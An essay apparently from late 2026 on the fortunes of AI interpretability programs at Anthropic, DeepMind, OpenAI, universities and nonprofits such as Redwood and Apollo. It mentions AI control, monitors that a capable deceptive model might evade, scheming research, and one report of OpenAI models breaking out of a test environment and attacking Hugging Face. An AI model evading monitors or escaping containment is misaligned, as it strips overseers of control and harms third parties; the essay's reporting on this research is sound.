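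The state of these tools suggests that Anthropic hadn't reached Amodei's goal when Lindsey wrote. On a strict reading of "by 2027", the company had four weeks left. If Amodei meant the end of 2027, it had almost 13 months, and most of the projects Lindsey has in mind should produce results by then or soon after. So the new priorities may be the team's best chance of meeting the goal, or at least coming close.

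The team still does some basic science. It studies how models think and generalize, and it is willing to describe them at several levels of detail instead of always working up from the smallest components. In April 2026, Anthropic published research on representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence what the model writes, followed in May by a tool for studying attention heads. The team also still works on autoencoders. Anthropic's June 2026 update includes a new version that works with averages over a whole turn of a conversation, and it describes autoencoders as a valuable tool.

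### Need and disappointment at Anthropic

Company reasons and scientific ones are harder to separate in Anthropic's case. Lindsey mostly describes needs created by the company's own models. If Claude had caused no incidents and still wrote down all its reasoning, there would be much less demand for forensic work and white-box monitoring. In that sense, the company changed the team's agenda by changing its product, without having to cut a budget or appoint a new manager.

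The rest of Anthropic was moving in the same direction. A few days before Lindsey's announcement, Mathur reported that the company had postponed training its next major model from November to January to strengthen security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Before adopting important changes to its training methods, Anthropic also planned to check whether they would make models harder to monitor. These checks will create more work for people who can read activations. In these circumstances, an interpretability team that kept to a ten-year plan would probably have had to defend it.

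However, the needs are real. On December 2, the day before Lindsey's announcement, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) described many monitoring techniques as new and poorly understood, and repeated a warning from May that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. AISI is a government body with no model to sell. Its assessment and OpenAI's report on its own model make it unlikely that Anthropic exaggerated the problem to justify a decision it had made for other reasons.

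There was scientific doubt at Anthropic as well. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a 2026 essay on the field, quotes Chris Olah as saying that much of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Olah has done more than almost anyone to promote the goal of full understanding, so his doubt carries some weight. But Nick Cammarata argued in October 2026 that the networks were easier to understand than the field had thought, which would be a reason to continue.

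Company reasons therefore seem to have mattered more at Anthropic than at DeepMind, although they were not bad reasons. DeepMind's team can cite a failed prediction that others can test on open models. Properly checking Anthropic's reasons would require access to Claude's internals, which Anthropic controls.

The two decisions also should not be counted as independent. Lindsey commented on a draft of the DeepMind announcement, which lists him among the people who had made its arguments earlier. At least three other people who commented, Josh Batson, Emmanuel Ameisen and Wes Gurnee, have worked on interpretability at Anthropic. Two teams that talk this much could easily make the same mistake at the same time.

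### The case for ambition and curiosity

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied to the DeepMind announcement within four days with a post called *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, another response from that December, describes the dispute as one between a pragmatic side that wants to base research on measurable safety tasks and an ambitious side that wants to understand a network completely from the bottom up.

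Gao's research on weight-sparse transformers shows what ambitious interpretability research can offer. His team used one of a model's circuits to correctly predict the model's mistakes. This is good work by DeepMind's standards, since its researchers accepted correct predictions as a proxy task in their announcement. But they doubted that the approach could ever apply to a leading model, and they saw no sign that building models in this form would become cheap enough. They wanted people to judge ambitious work by what it achieves on tasks.

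The December 2025 response falls between the two. Its author agrees with the pragmatic side that research has to start from real behavior and data, but thinks both sides have missed something, and offers a method called Predictive Concept Decoders.

David Bau of Northeastern University, who had commented on DeepMind's draft, defended research driven by curiosity. One of his group's best-known papers shows both what such work can achieve and how it can mislead. The researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked for directions to the tower, the edited model gave directions to Rome, which suggested that it had a connected picture of the world and not just a memorized sentence. The paper was also an early use of activation patching, a technique that pragmatic researchers rely on too. It involves copying activations from one run of a model into another to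 find out which part holds a piece of information.

Nanda admires the paper but told Wiblin that it is easy to draw too strong a conclusion from it. The edit may have added a new fact strongly enough to override the old one without removing it. The technique came out of curiosity, and later researchers found its limits by testing it on other questions. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model might answer Rome. This matters for safety because a developer who thinks they have deleted dangerous knowledge from a model may only have covered it up.

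Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a broader objection in the comments on Google DeepMind's announcement. He thinks that asking how each project will have an impact, preferably within ten years, steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked it out. Ngo also worries that under the pragmatic approach, a project meant to stop models from behaving differently in tests might end up producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders instead. He did consider pragmatic interpretability more principled than most of the other work he was criticizing.

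Rohin Shah, who the DeepMind team says held many of its views first, replied that nearly all progress comes from gradual improvements. He argued that monitoring, better oversight and similar measures could each be what prevents a catastrophe, even if nobody can know in advance that they will be enough. Ngo answered that relying on them means relying on luck, and that such work can also do harm. Shah agreed that any part of the field might make things worse but expected the overall effect to be clearly good.

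Their disagreement is therefore mostly about whether partial measures add up. If they do, a team should work on the nearest useful problem and then the next. If the last few percent of a model can undo everything else, the team needs something close to full understanding. In July 2025, Wiblin had asked Nanda what use it was to understand 90% of a model if the deception might be in the other 10%. Nanda answered that no method will ever give certainty, so researchers should combine several imperfect ones. That is a good answer if the methods fail in different places, but it is weaker against a model capable enough to look for the gap they have in common.

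The DeepMind researchers thought that undirected, curiosity-driven research might produce the biggest discoveries. They disagreed among themselves about how much of it to do, and they wanted some of the field to continue with it. But they suspected that too many people were already doing it, simply because they enjoyed it.

The DeepMind researchers' own account of Lindsey's group also gives a reason to doubt the two-week limit. One project Lindsey supervised began with a vague question, "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays when it talks to users. The team tried things for a month or two with no definite goal before finding a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the character. They could then ask whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind's researchers accept that the project might have gone nowhere if it had needed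 a proxy task from the start. They make an exception for Lindsey's group because it has unusually good judgment and sees new models before anyone else, and they don't expect most readers to be in that position.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a group is unlikely to keep both standards for long, because when one project improves a safety score and another improves someone's understanding, the group will favor the score, which is easier to compare. Lindsey's group was a counterexample in 2025, when it used objective tasks mainly as a final check on its findings. It will be a better test of the essay's argument now that the whole team expects its work to produce useful results within 18 months.

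### Which questions lose a host

DeepMind addressed its advice to the marginal researcher, the next person choosing a project, so the advice depends on what everyone else is doing. In December 2025 the team believed that most people in the field preferred basic science, though it admitted this was hard to judge. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability. That figure is rough, since the review also connects the approach with people as different as Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers. If the numbers were right and nobody else had switched approaches, adding another pragmatic researcher was probably a good idea.

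Since then, Anthropic's team, which was among the strongest supporters of the older agenda, has moved away from it. If other groups follow, the same argument will eventually favor the opposite choice, but no one is responsible for noticing when. Even if each team makes a sound decision about its own work, the field can end up with too few people on a question that all the teams consider worth studying.

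A safety team is most likely to drop the questions it doesn't need to answer. DeepMind's researchers think a network has some clear structure, which explains the main reasons for its behavior, and many messy rules of thumb that also affect its performance. Recent successes come from the clear part, and the team is content to work around the rest. A team with an 18-month deadline is unlikely to spend it studying the messy part. The same is probably true of autoencoders' reconstruction error and of concepts that a network spreads across several layers.

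Some companies still support research on these questions. OpenAI is funding Gao's work on sparse models, and Goodfire employs Cammarata. But the OpenAI work depends heavily on one researcher, and Goodfire has to earn back its investors' money.

Researchers elsewhere could do much of the rest with open-weight models, since studying superposition or self-repair doesn't require the newest version of Claude. But they can't replace DeepMind and Anthropic in testing whether an explanation from a small model also holds for the largest closed ones. If the two companies stop doing that, anyone who works out how a smaller network functions will need their permission to check whether the explanation applies to their models.

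## How university groups and nonprofits gain and lose programs

University groups and nonprofits could take up some of the questions that DeepMind and Anthropic are leaving. Universities can't order professors to produce useful results within 18 months, and nonprofits have no shareholders. But professors depend on grants that run out and students who graduate, and two nonprofits that once did a lot of interpretability research have dropped it.

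### A professor, a few grants and some students

Most university programs have a single professor in charge, and doctoral students run most of the experiments. A tenured professor is very hard to fire and can work on an unfashionable question for decades. The university pays the professor's salary but little of the cost of research, so the professor applies for grants to pay for students, engineers and computing. These grants commonly last three to five years, and the professor has to start on the next application well before the current grant ends.

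University groups lose students even when everything goes well. If a group has ten doctoral students who each stay five years, two leave and two start every year. After five years, only the professor remembers how the first experiments worked. If companies start hiring the students a year early, the group shrinks to eight and no longer has any fifth-year students, who were its most experienced.

Max Tegmark made his name in cosmology and later turned his MIT group toward AI, a change that tenure makes much safer. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Josh Engels, Tegmark and three colleagues found that some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. According to *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey, rotating the circle by one step turns any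 day into the next, so the arrangement of the points is part of how the model computes. A sparse autoencoder that gives each day its own dictionary entry loses this information.

Funding for that paper came from private donors, including the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, and from the US government. Two of its five authors have since worked at AI companies, Engels at Google DeepMind and Wes Gurnee at Anthropic. Both still do interpretability research, but Tegmark has had to train replacements.

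David Bau's group at Northeastern University has lost people in the same way. Samuel Marks, a postdoctoral researcher there, went to Anthropic, and Aaron Mueller, another member, became a professor at Boston University. Both departures are equal losses for the group, but Mueller can now train his own students, while Marks's new colleagues are Anthropic employees who need the company's permission to publish.

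Professors may also leave for companies, at least temporarily. Goodfire says its team includes "professors on leave". A university usually keeps a professor's job open during a leave, which makes trying a company less risky. The leave is harder on students who stay behind and need an adviser.

### How outsiders get inside a large model

Bau's group also runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that gives researchers access to the internals of large open-weight models. In May 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic computing research in the US, awarded Northeastern $9 million to build it. NSF said academic researchers lacked this kind of access to leading language models at the time.

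NDIF does for outsiders roughly what Anthropic's internal tool, Garcon, does for the company's employees. *NNsight and NDIF* gives a small example with Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's open-weight models. The researcher enters "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to 10. This reverses the meaning of what the model writes next, so it may write "lie" instead of "truth".

The researcher describes this change in a few lines of Python using a program called NNsight. NNsight records the lines as an intervention graph instead of running them immediately. The graph lists the operations in the experiment and how each depends on the others. It connects to the model through "getters", which take a value out of the model, and "setters", which put a changed value back in. In the example, a setter puts 10 into the three neurons and a getter collects the model's output.

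The researcher can send the graph to NDIF, where the model is already in memory, by changing one setting. If the model is split across many chips, each chip receives the whole graph but handles only its own piece. NDIF returns only the values the researcher asked to save. NNsight rejects an experiment that uses the result of a later step to change an earlier step that the result depends on, because neither step could run first.

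With this arrangement, a student who wants to change three neurons in the 405-billion-parameter Llama model writes almost the same code as for the small one, and someone else handles splitting the model across chips. It also saves hardware, because NDIF can run experiments from several groups on one copy of the model. Ten groups that each loaded their own copy on a campus cluster would tie up at least 110 high-end chips, many of them idle while the researchers wrote code. A rival system, Petals, spreads a model across computers that belong to many people, but it has to send activations over the internet for every custom experiment.

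NDIF solves the engineering problem by employing three software engineers. Its website also lists Bau as director, four other Northeastern professors who share responsibility for the grant, and an outreach manager. The other professors' involvement makes the service more likely than an ordinary research group to survive if its leader leaves. But it needs this grant, or another like it, to keep its engineers.

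NDIF says its computing capacity comes from Delta, a system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Northeastern does not own the chips. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* says the service would use DeltaAI, a newer cluster in NSF's computing portfolio. NDIF therefore relies on NSF for both staff and hardware. A company's interpretability team depends on the company's executives in the same way, although NSF generally commits money for years rather than a quarter at a time.

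### The grant cuts of 2025 and 2026

NDIF depended on US government funding, which became less reliable during the project's first two years. In April 2025 NSF began terminating grants, at first mostly for research on diversity and misinformation, and it ended more than 1,500 within a few months. The White House also proposed cutting the agency's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress rejected most of that cut in January 2026.

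NDIF survived, and its website now offers the service free of charge. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a review of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), includes NDIF among its examples. The NAIRR gives American researchers access to computing power and other AI resources that they could not afford on their own.

The subject probably helped, because the White House called for government investment in interpretability in its July 2025 AI Action Plan while it was trying to shrink most of NSF. Money for AI computing has also grown. *Two Years In*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit partner of the NAIRR, describes the resource as moving from a trial to a permanent service, with $35 million from NSF for an operations center. In 2026 NSF announced another $100 million for state and regional centers that will give researchers computing power and data.

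Researchers working on a favored subject could still lose federal funding because of their university. In the spring of 2025, the government froze or cancelled over $2 billion in research funding at Harvard during a dispute that had little to do with the research. A federal judge ruled in September that this was illegal. Harvard has interpretability researchers, and anyone there with a federal grant could have lost it however well the work was going. Companies can also cut good research for unrelated reasons, but the people who make those decisions work in the same organization as the researchers.

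The cuts also affected students. NSF's graduate fellowships pay doctoral students directly, and one of them supported the MIT research on days of the week. In April 2025 NSF offered 1,000 fellowships, about half the usual number, and added only 500 more in June. Lists of terminated grants don't include students who would have gone into interpretability in 2025 but did something else.

It is therefore hard to say how much the cuts hurt interpretability as a whole. Groups often pay for the work out of several grants with broader titles, so searching terminated awards for the word "interpretability" would miss many losses. The largest public investment in the field survived, but smaller groups may well have lost a student or a year of funding without announcing it. The new money for computing will not replace either one, because access to a supercomputer doesn't cover a student's living costs.

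The sums are also small by company standards. NDIF's whole grant equals 6% of what investors put into Goodfire in February 2026. Goodfire says in *Our Series B*, its announcement of that investment, that it has recruited its team partly from "top research universities". Those universities had already paid for much of these recruits' training.

### What outsiders can study

In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their computing resources. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower. Only 10% could use Nvidia's H100s. The sample is small, and unhappy researchers may have been more willing to answer. Jack Merullo, a coauthor, studied the internals of language models as a doctoral student at Brown and later joined Goodfire.

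The second part of the same paper was more encouraging. The researchers worked out how to retrain Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on four chips in 18 days. The original run had used 64 chips for three days, so the new method took less than half as much chip time. A university group willing to wait can therefore train a small model from scratch, change something in the training and see what happens inside the model.

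Most groups study small models. *NNsight and NDIF* surveyed interpretability papers from February 2023 onward and found that 60.6% used only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. The researchers were building a service to fix this problem, so they had an interest in finding it. Some of the surveyed groups surely chose small models because circuits are easier to find in them. But models that barely beat guessing are poorly suited to studying deception or long-term planning.

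With a service like NDIF or a few good chips, outsiders can test whether an SAE beats a simpler method, look for circuits, and check a company's findings on other models, as researchers did with OpenAI's persona features. They can sometimes study training better than they could with a leading company's model. EleutherAI, a nonprofit, released Pythia with its training data and 154 saved versions from different points in training, so anyone can see when a circuit first appears. OpenAI and Anthropic publish nothing comparable for their newest models.

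Outsiders can't investigate a particular incident involving a closed model, because the evidence is in activations that only the company can record. They also can't check the company's claim that Claude Mythos 5.2 does more of its reasoning without writing it down. If they find the same behavior in an open model, the claim becomes more believable. But failing to find it would be only weak evidence about Claude, because the open model may not be capable enough or its developer may have trained it differently.

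A university program can depend on companies' strategies even if no company manages it. NDIF also relies on companies for open models, because it doesn't train its own. If Meta and other developers stopped releasing large models, NDIF could keep running the existing ones, but its users would be studying increasingly outdated systems.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, estimates how much scientists depend on a prominent colleague. It compares the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly with similar researchers whose eminent coauthors were still alive. The paper uses deaths rather than job changes because whatever causes a scientist to move, such as a loss of funding, may also affect the output of the people left behind.

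After a scientist died, their coauthors' rate of publication, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8% on average and did not recover. The decline was larger for coauthors who worked on similar subjects, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas. Working nearby or being friends with the scientist seemed to matter less.

The modest loss of 5 to 8% probably understates the effect on people in a professor's own group. The coauthors in the study held faculty positions, so most would have had a salary and research of their own. A second-year doctoral student has neither and may have to change subjects to find a new adviser. The exact number also may not apply to AI researchers, whose equipment and funding differ from those of life scientists.

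Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin later studied whole fields in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). After a leading scientist died, former collaborators published less in the scientist's field, but people who had never worked with the scientist published markedly more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader's approach while the leader was alive.

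Together, the two papers suggest that a particular research agenda depends on its leader much more than the wider subject does. If Bau left Northeastern, his students' projects would probably suffer, but other people might find uses for NDIF that he had not thought of. Newcomers could also bring new ideas to a company, but only if management hired them, whereas anyone with an open model and a grant can start working in a university field. At OpenAI, several years passed between Chris Olah's departure and the next group's first well-known results.

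### Redwood Research gives up interpretability

Nonprofits don't have tenure and usually have no students to support, so their directors can choose a new direction in a week if the donors agree. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has changed direction at least twice. It began with adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. Redwood stopped this work after several months of less progress than it wanted.

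Redwood Research focused mainly on interpretability for a while, and Buck Shlegeris led that research as chief technology officer. In 2022 he and four colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has to detect that John appears twice and predict "Mary". They identified 26 attention heads that together do this, which at the time was one of the most complete explanations of a behavior in a real language model.

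Redwood also developed a strict test for such explanations, called causal scrubbing. An explanation implies that some activations don't matter for a given task. Researchers replace those activations with ones taken from other inputs and check whether the model still performs as well. They can then calculate how much of its performance the explanation accounts for:

recovered = (*L*ᵣ − *L*ₛ) ÷ (*L*ᵣ − *L*ₘ)

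*L*ₘ is the prediction error of the untouched model, *L*ₛ is the error after the replacement, and *L*ᵣ is the error when the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that accounts for nothing scores 0. An explanation that looked convincing in a diagram could score well below 1, even for a small model.

By the end of 2023, Redwood had turned to AI control, the study of how a company could safely use a model that might be working against it. For example, a weaker but trusted model can check code written by the stronger one. In a December 2023 discussion with Neel Nanda and others, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt argued that researchers' explanations of language models were still far too incomplete for safety work to rely on. Control appealed to him and Shlegeris partly because it doesn't require anyone to understand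 the model.

Redwood's reasons were therefore mostly scientific. It had built a way to measure explanations, was disappointed by the results, and had little to gain from criticizing research it had spent years on. Others could apply the same test to the same small models. DeepMind's team reached a related conclusion two years later.

Redwood may also have had an organizational reason to drop interpretability. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a hostile forum post about Redwood, pointed out that a co-chief executive of its primary funder, Open Philanthropy, sat on its small board, and that Redwood had few senior machine learning researchers. An organization like that might well prefer a subject in which it didn't have to compete with specialists at Anthropic and DeepMind. But the post contains no evidence that Open Philanthropy asked Redwood to drop interpretability.

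After their first paper on control, Shlegeris and Greenblatt seriously considered closing Redwood and going to work at AI companies. Employees who asked about job security could not get a very reassuring answer. Redwood stayed open. When a team at a company dissolves, its members can often move to another team, but someone at a small nonprofit may have nowhere else to go within it.

### Apollo Research chooses evaluations

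Apollo Research, founded in 2023 to detect deceptive behavior in AI, had two technical teams. One ran evaluations, in which researchers give a model a task and an opportunity to deceive them. The other, led by Lee Sharkey, studied interpretability. At the end of 2024, Apollo wanted to do more of both kinds of work.

Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) argues that most interpretability research follows whatever the leading AI companies are doing. It proposes that an organization outside those companies should improve interpretability methods and look for flaws in them, and adds, "We would like to become that organization". Apollo needed a large donor to do this. It had enough money for about nine months at a time and was looking for donors who would regularly give seven-figure sums. Fundraising took a lot of its leaders' time away from research and management, and they admitted that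 their salaries were uncompetitive.

Apollo Research ended its interpretability program within months. *Apollo Research (org)*, a list of its posts on the forum LessWrong, has nothing on interpretability after April 2025. Lee Sharkey had left for Goodfire by the time the podcast AXRP published its interview with him, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), that June. Apollo never announced the end of the program on its blog, although the blog covers topics such as a change of testing software. An outsider would have had to notice that the papers had stopped, as when a company team loses its compute without an announcement.

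Sharkey explained in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution that Apollo's leaders had decided to "double down" on evaluations, which left the interpretability team "a bit in the lurch". He said that everyone had agreed with the decision. He joined Goodfire with two colleagues, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, suggested that Goodfire could raise far more money for computing than an organization funded by philanthropy, and Sharkey agreed completely.

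Sharkey was still somewhat involved with Apollo and may have been polite about it, but the explanation fits the other evidence. Apollo's evaluations were in demand. It had tested OpenAI's o1 model before release, and newspapers had covered the results. Interpretability had no such customers. Scientific disappointment does not explain the decision, because Apollo had called the early results of its main interpretability project encouraging. These were company reasons in the sense used for OpenAI, although Apollo was not yet a company.

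In January 2026, Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a company that has shareholders but also a stated public purpose. It said it expected demand for its evaluations to grow beyond what a nonprofit could serve (Apollo Research, 2026). Investors had funded a new product team, which was building tools to monitor AI coding agents. To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved a board seat for someone independent of the company and its funders. It gave the seat to Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had counted the departures from OpenAI's safety teams.

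Apollo Research changed its agenda again soon afterwards. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that Apollo's researchers had moved from testing for scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, to what they call the science of scheming. They now study how changes in training might make future models more likely to scheme. Apollo has changed its research direction both as a nonprofit and as a company.

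### Apollo's method at Goodfire

Sharkey's team continued almost without a break. At Apollo it had been working on parameter decomposition, which splits up a model's weights instead of its activations. An SAE may find separate features for a cat lying down and a cat standing up because the activations differ, even if the model treats every cat the same way and the distinction exists in the data but plays no part in the computation. Sharkey thinks researchers should first find the separate computations a network performs and then ask which concepts those computations use.

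The first version, published under Apollo's name in January 2025, was designed to split a network's weights into simple parts that add up to the original, with as few parts as possible active for any one input. It worked on toy models but needed a great deal of memory, because every part was as large as the whole network. It also gave wrong estimates of some parts' importance, because it measured how much a tiny change in a part would affect the output. That effect can be close to zero for a part that already works perfectly.

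The second version came out under Goodfire's name in June 2025. It breaks each matrix of weights, *W*, into many very simple pieces:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *u*ₘ*v*ₘᵀ

Each piece reads from one direction in the activations, *v*, and writes to another, *u*. For every input, a small network predicts how important each piece is, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

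*g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, the piece always stays at full strength. If *g* is 0, its strength varies at random, which should make no difference if the piece really is unimportant for that input. Training penalizes changes in the model's output and also penalizes high values of *g*, so the method learns to mark a piece as important only when the model can't do without it.

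This version found the right mechanisms on toy problems with known answers. In May 2026, Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* introduced a third version and applied the approach to full language models for the first time. By then, the agenda had been at Goodfire longer than it had been public at Apollo. The move seems to have done it little harm and may even have made the larger experiments affordable.

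While some of his colleagues at the nonprofit Apollo went to Goodfire, Stefan Heimersheim, who had worked on parameter decomposition and detecting deception, went to FAR.AI, another nonprofit, and stayed until February 2026. According to FAR.AI's profile, *Stefan Heimersheim*, he then joined Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose influence on the field Apollo had wanted to balance.

### Changing strategy without shareholders

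Nonprofits also change strategy. Redwood and Apollo both dropped interpretability while Anthropic and DeepMind were still paying for large programs, and neither nonprofit was under pressure to release a product or protect a stock price. At each, a few leaders thought another subject would do more good, and the budget was too small to keep several programs going in case they were wrong. A large company can afford to keep ten people on a doubtful project for years, and sometimes does so only because nobody has acted to end it.

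These two examples don't show that nonprofits change direction more often. They are well known partly because they did change, and both belong to a small community of AI safety organizations that share donors and read one another's arguments. EleutherAI still had authors on the 2025 review of the field's open problems. A nonprofit with an endowment might also behave differently from one with nine months of funding.

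At a university, nobody could have told Bau to give up interpretability for evaluations, as Apollo's leaders decided to do, but Northeastern also can't quickly give him 20 more engineers. The same independence lets a professor keep pursuing a bad question, and students may find it hard to object because the professor will write their references.

In 2024, Apollo wanted a body independent of the leading AI companies to test interpretability methods. Such a body still has no obvious host. Sharkey's team could do some of the work at Goodfire, but Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire and OpenAI is a customer. A university group has fewer conflicts of interest, but it would probably need NDIF or something like it to run the tests, and a grant long enough to keep the people who know how to run them.

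## Measuring how long teams and programs last

The best-known cases are poor evidence of how often interpretability programs end, because people mostly write about a team when something happens to it. A fair estimate must also include the teams that carried on, and it needs a rule for what counts as an ending. In the table below, a program counts as ended when its host stops doing interpretability research. It counts as continuing if the host still employs people to do the work, even if the program has lost its parent unit, its leader or its original goals.

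### Interpretability programs by host

Companies seldom announce when an interpretability team starts. DeepMind's team already existed when Neel Nanda joined it in 2023. Its leader stepped down a few months later and Nanda took over, according to Hindustan Times' *How Neel Nanda came to lead a Google DeepMind team*. He still led interpretability there in October 2026, when IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quoted him.

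For universities and nonprofits, the only public evidence is often a paper's author list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from November, has authors at the nonprofit EleutherAI and at Tel Aviv University. The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues also has authors at both, so each had people in the field at both dates. "By" in the table marks the earliest year with such evidence, and the program may be older.

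| Program | Start | State in late 2026 | What changed | Related papers two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Circuits | About 2018 | Ended in 2021 | Leader left | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| OpenAI, present team | 2023 | Active | Parent team dissolved in May 2024 | Until at least November 2025 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Active | Goals changed in 2026 | Too early |
| Google DeepMind | By 2023 | Active | New leader in 2023, new goals in 2025 | Yes after the new leader, too early for the new goals |
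| Goodfire | 2024 | Active | Nothing comparable | – |
| Redwood Research (nonprofit) | By 2022 | Ended by late 2023 | Turned to AI control | None known from Redwood |
| Apollo Research (nonprofit until 2026) | 2023 | Ended in 2025 | Turned to evaluations | Too early, but Goodfire published a sequel in 2026 |
| EleutherAI (nonprofit) | By 2025 | Active | Nothing known | – |
| Northeastern, David Bau's group | By 2024 | Active | Members left for Anthropic and Boston University | – |
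| MIT, Max Tegmark's group | By 2024 | Active when last documented, in 2025 | Members left for companies | Too early |
| Tel Aviv, Mor Geva's group | By 2025 | Active | Nothing known | – |

Only two of the three endings, Circuits and Redwood, are old enough for the two-year check, and only Circuits clearly passes it.

An author list is weak evidence that a program is secure. Six of the 29 authors on the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues worked at Apollo, more than at any other organization, but Apollo's interpretability program ended within months. Author lists are more useful for tracking where researchers go. The review lists Jeff Wu, who had managed the core researchers on OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder, at Anthropic. It lists William Saunders, another researcher OpenAI lost in 2024, at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

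Team names can also mislead. In December 2025 the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* listed two separate teams at Anthropic, Interpretability under Chris Olah and Model Psychiatry under Jack Lindsey. A year later Lindsey announced the interpretability team's new priorities. Anthropic may have merged the two teams, or the review may have made a distinction that mattered little inside the company. Someone who tracked only names might record Model Psychiatry's disappearance as the end of a team.

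### OpenAI's other safety teams

OpenAI has closed or rearranged enough safety teams to allow a rough calculation of how long they last. Besides Superalignment, it has had teams called AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. None of these three was an interpretability team. They are useful only as a comparison, because they were in the same company and depended on the same executives.

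OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for very capable AI, ended in 2024. It has no clear public starting date, so the calculation cannot include it.

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's Mission Alignment team on September 25, 2024, the same day that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said she was leaving. The team promoted the company's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Early in 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the group's seven employees to other teams. The group's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". He and the safety leader Johannes Heidecke had both left the company by August, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

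OpenAI's Preparedness team is harder to classify because its status is disputed. OpenAI announced the team in October 2023 to work out whether its models could cause catastrophes and how to contain the danger. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

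Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, sets out both the newspaper's account and OpenAI's. In the newspaper's account, senior staff in existing teams took over separate areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and apparently nobody lost a job. OpenAI also describes separate research leaders for these subjects, all of whom report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two accounts differ mostly on whether people who work under that arrangement are still a team. Someone who cares about the amount of work might say they are, but someone who wants one group to be responsible for the whole risk has good reason to disagree.

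### Endings per team-year

Teams have existed for different lengths of time, so the share of teams that ended would be a misleading measure. A yearly rate corrects for this:

*r* = *E* ÷ *T*

Here *E* is the number of endings and *T* is the sum of the years each team existed. A team that existed for 18 months adds 1.5 years to *T*, whether or not it ended.

Superalignment lasted 10 months and Mission Alignment about 16. If Preparedness ended in July 2026, it lasted 33 months, so there were three endings in a combined 59 months, or 4.9 team-years, a rate of 3 ÷ 4.9 = 0.61 endings per team-year. If Preparedness still exists, it has lasted 37 months, and the rate is 2 ÷ 5.3 = 0.38. At a constant rate *r*, the average team would last 1 ÷ *r* years, which is 1.6 years if Preparedness ended and 2.6 if it still exists.

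Both rates are probably much too high, since Superalignment and Mission Alignment were chosen for the sample because they had ended. Four company interpretability teams in the table are still active, and they add about 13 team-years and no endings. Anthropic's team accounts for five of those years, counted from its first long paper in December 2021, and DeepMind's for 2.9, counted from the end of 2023. OpenAI's current team accounts for 2.6, counted from the end of Superalignment to avoid counting the same months twice, and Goodfire's for 2.5.

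| Teams counted | Endings | Team-years | Endings per team-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three OpenAI safety teams, if Preparedness ended | 3 | 4.9 | 0.61 |
| The same three, if Preparedness continues | 2 | 5.3 | 0.38 |
| With four surviving interpretability teams, if Preparedness ended | 3 | 17.9 | 0.17 |
| With the same four, if Preparedness continues | 2 | 18.3 | 0.11 |

Either way, the rate falls by more than 70% only because the sample includes different teams. The lower figures aren't reliable either, because they mix different kinds of team and the four added teams are in the sample because they survived. Comparing teams within OpenAI would be better. The *Shallow Review* listed eight other safety groups there in December 2025, including Alignment, Robustness and Model Policy. Their starting dates are not public, but if each had existed for just one year without ending, including them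 would lower the rate from 0.61 to 0.23.

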